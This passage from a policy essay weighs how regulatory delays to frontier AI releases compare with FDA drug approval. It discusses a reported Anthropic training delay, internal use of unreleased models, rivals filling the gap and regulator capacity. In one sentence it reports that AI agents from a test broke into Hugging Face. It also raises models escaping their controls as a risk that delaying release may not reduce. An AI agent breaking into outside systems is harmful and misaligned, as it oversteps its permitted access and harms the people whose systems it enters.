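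This explains why an agency might be slow without being hostile to the applicant, and why pressure speeds it up. In an earlier study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when they treated diseases with wealthy patient groups or heavy press coverage, both of which make waiting more damaging to the agency. The AI Office cannot delay a model's release by waiting, because the developer decides when to release it.

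*Research and the Approval Process* (2019), by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, models the applicant's side. A company pays for research a little at a time, hoping to persuade a regulator to approve its product. It stops when it succeeds or when more research is no longer worth the money. If the regulator demands too much evidence, the company may abandon its research, and the regulator learns nothing more.

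Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the company decide is better for society when research is expensive enough. But they measure the benefit to society by adding up what the company and the evaluator gain, so their result supports leaving release decisions to AI developers only if the evaluator's interests include those of everyone a model might harm.

Carpenter returned to the subject with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which considers whether governments could require frontier models to pass tests and obtain approval before release. They say the product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. They also say nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some possible harms, which can spread from one user to many. Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these difficulties by improving their tests and learning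 from other kinds of AI regulation.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their paper, is more favourable to approval regulation, but also recommends preparations before governments apply it to frontier models. A standstill would give the regulator the leverage it lacks, but not a reliable way to tell when a model is safe enough. Without one, the questions could go on indefinitely.

### Anthropic's six weeks

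On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model, though no regulator had requested this. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

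Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision to delay. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay may continue if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January.

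Some reports described this as a six-week delay to a release, but Amodei mentioned delayed releases separately. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. He gave no length for that pause.

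If the later start also pushes the release back by six weeks, the delay will cost Anthropic about $780 million in revenue under the 10% assumption. That is only about half a percent of the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit that the company had at the end of September. It then raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

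Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This does not show that markets reward delay, because investors may have had other reasons to buy. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

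Anthropic can therefore bear a delay more than three times as long as OpenAI's. This weakens any claim that a few weeks of government testing would ruin a leading developer. But Anthropic chose the timing, kept selling its existing models and could end the delay whenever it liked. A regulator that intervenes just before a launch disrupts plans the developer has already made with its customers. A small developer with one product and little cash would also suffer much more from a delay.

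The episode has mixed implications for a regulator's leverage. A developer that can easily wait six weeks is more likely to agree to a voluntary wait, but for the same reason a standstill would put less pressure on it to make concessions.

It is also unclear how often Anthropic would do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as saying that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But a month later Anthropic did slow down, at least briefly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term costs to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

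### Using the model before its release

The company that built a delayed model can still use it internally. This matters little if the main danger is misuse by customers, but if the danger is that the model will escape its controls or be stolen, delaying the release may barely reduce the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test and had not been sold to customers.

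Internal use also makes waiting easier for the company. It can have the unreleased model write code and help develop its successor, using computers that would otherwise serve customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A release delay still lets such a company put the model to one of its most valuable uses, and might even speed up the next model.

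A regulator could respond by restricting internal use as well. The unpublished American framework reportedly does this during its 30-day review. Amodei reports that Anthropic has delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on improving later ones. According to Nolan, Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days if the new model is significantly more powerful. Fable 5's successor came 84 days after it, so 14 days is a sixth of that interval and 90 days is longer than all of it. The longer wait would seriously slow a company that relies on each model to help build the next. It would also be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not what employees do with it.

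### When rivals fill the gap

If one company waits, its customers can use another company's model. The delayed company loses money, and the public may be no safer. In its filing, Anthropic warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

Delaying one model does little for safety if rivals' models have the same dangerous abilities, which was Anthropic's complaint about the June order. But if the delayed model is far more dangerous than anything else available, the delay protects people until someone else catches up.

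A 13-day wait would also do a company much less commercial harm if every frontier developer had to wait equally long. This may explain why Amodei combined his announcement with a call for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers need to slow down, but that a complete pause in AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

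Common rules do not cover every developer. The American framework excludes open models, and a country's rules do not bind a foreign developer that sells nothing there. A few weeks' delay would probably not let a distant competitor catch up, but repeated delays to every model could.

### Running out of staff or questions

Following up on questions takes much more work than writing them. When the AI Office sent its first letters, it had only about one evaluator for each company it wrote to.

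Under a standstill like the FDA's, a shortage of staff makes delays longer, because companies cannot sell until an official reaches their applications. The AI Office has no standstill, so companies go on selling while its officials catch up, and a shortage of staff makes the office easy to ignore.

Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models. If such outside evaluators also reported to the regulator, it would not have to start each review from scratch. But they would need protection from the developer, because a company that can end their access at will can discourage unwelcome findings.

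A regulator is more likely to lose credibility than to run out of questions. If companies ignore three rounds of questions without penalty, they will expect to get away with ignoring the fourth. The probability they assign to a penalty (p) then falls, so even a large penalty (F) has little effect.

### Waiting without testing

Carpenter's option to wait has value only if the agency might learn something or someone uses the time to reduce the danger, because delay alone does not make a model safer. For example, government staff evaluated GPT-5.6 during OpenAI's 13 days, but they have published nothing to show that they found or fixed a danger.

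Delay worked against thalidomide with little testing, but only because the drug was already on sale abroad, where its effects came to light. If a developer holds a frontier model back everywhere, its dangers can't come to light that way, so the evidence has to come from tests, use inside the company or a limited release.

A limited release can make the wait useful even if the government tests nothing. If banks or power companies get a model before the public does, they can use it to find and repair flaws that hackers might later exploit with the same model. The benefit depends on how quickly they can make the repairs. Thirteen days may be enough to fix a bug in one program, but not to replace old equipment across an electricity network.

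Amodei made a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and added that developers must use the extra time wisely. He has since suggested that a government could slow progress by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training and release of more capable models until their safeguards improve. According to Johnson, Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

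A block of that kind would meet one of the tests for an honest request much better than an open-ended series of questions, because the regulator would have to say what would satisfy it. Anthropic's pause in releases comes close, since it is supposed to end when the company's misuse classifiers meet a higher standard. The condition for ending the delay to its next training run is vaguer. Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress, and Amodei has not given a measure that outsiders could use to check.
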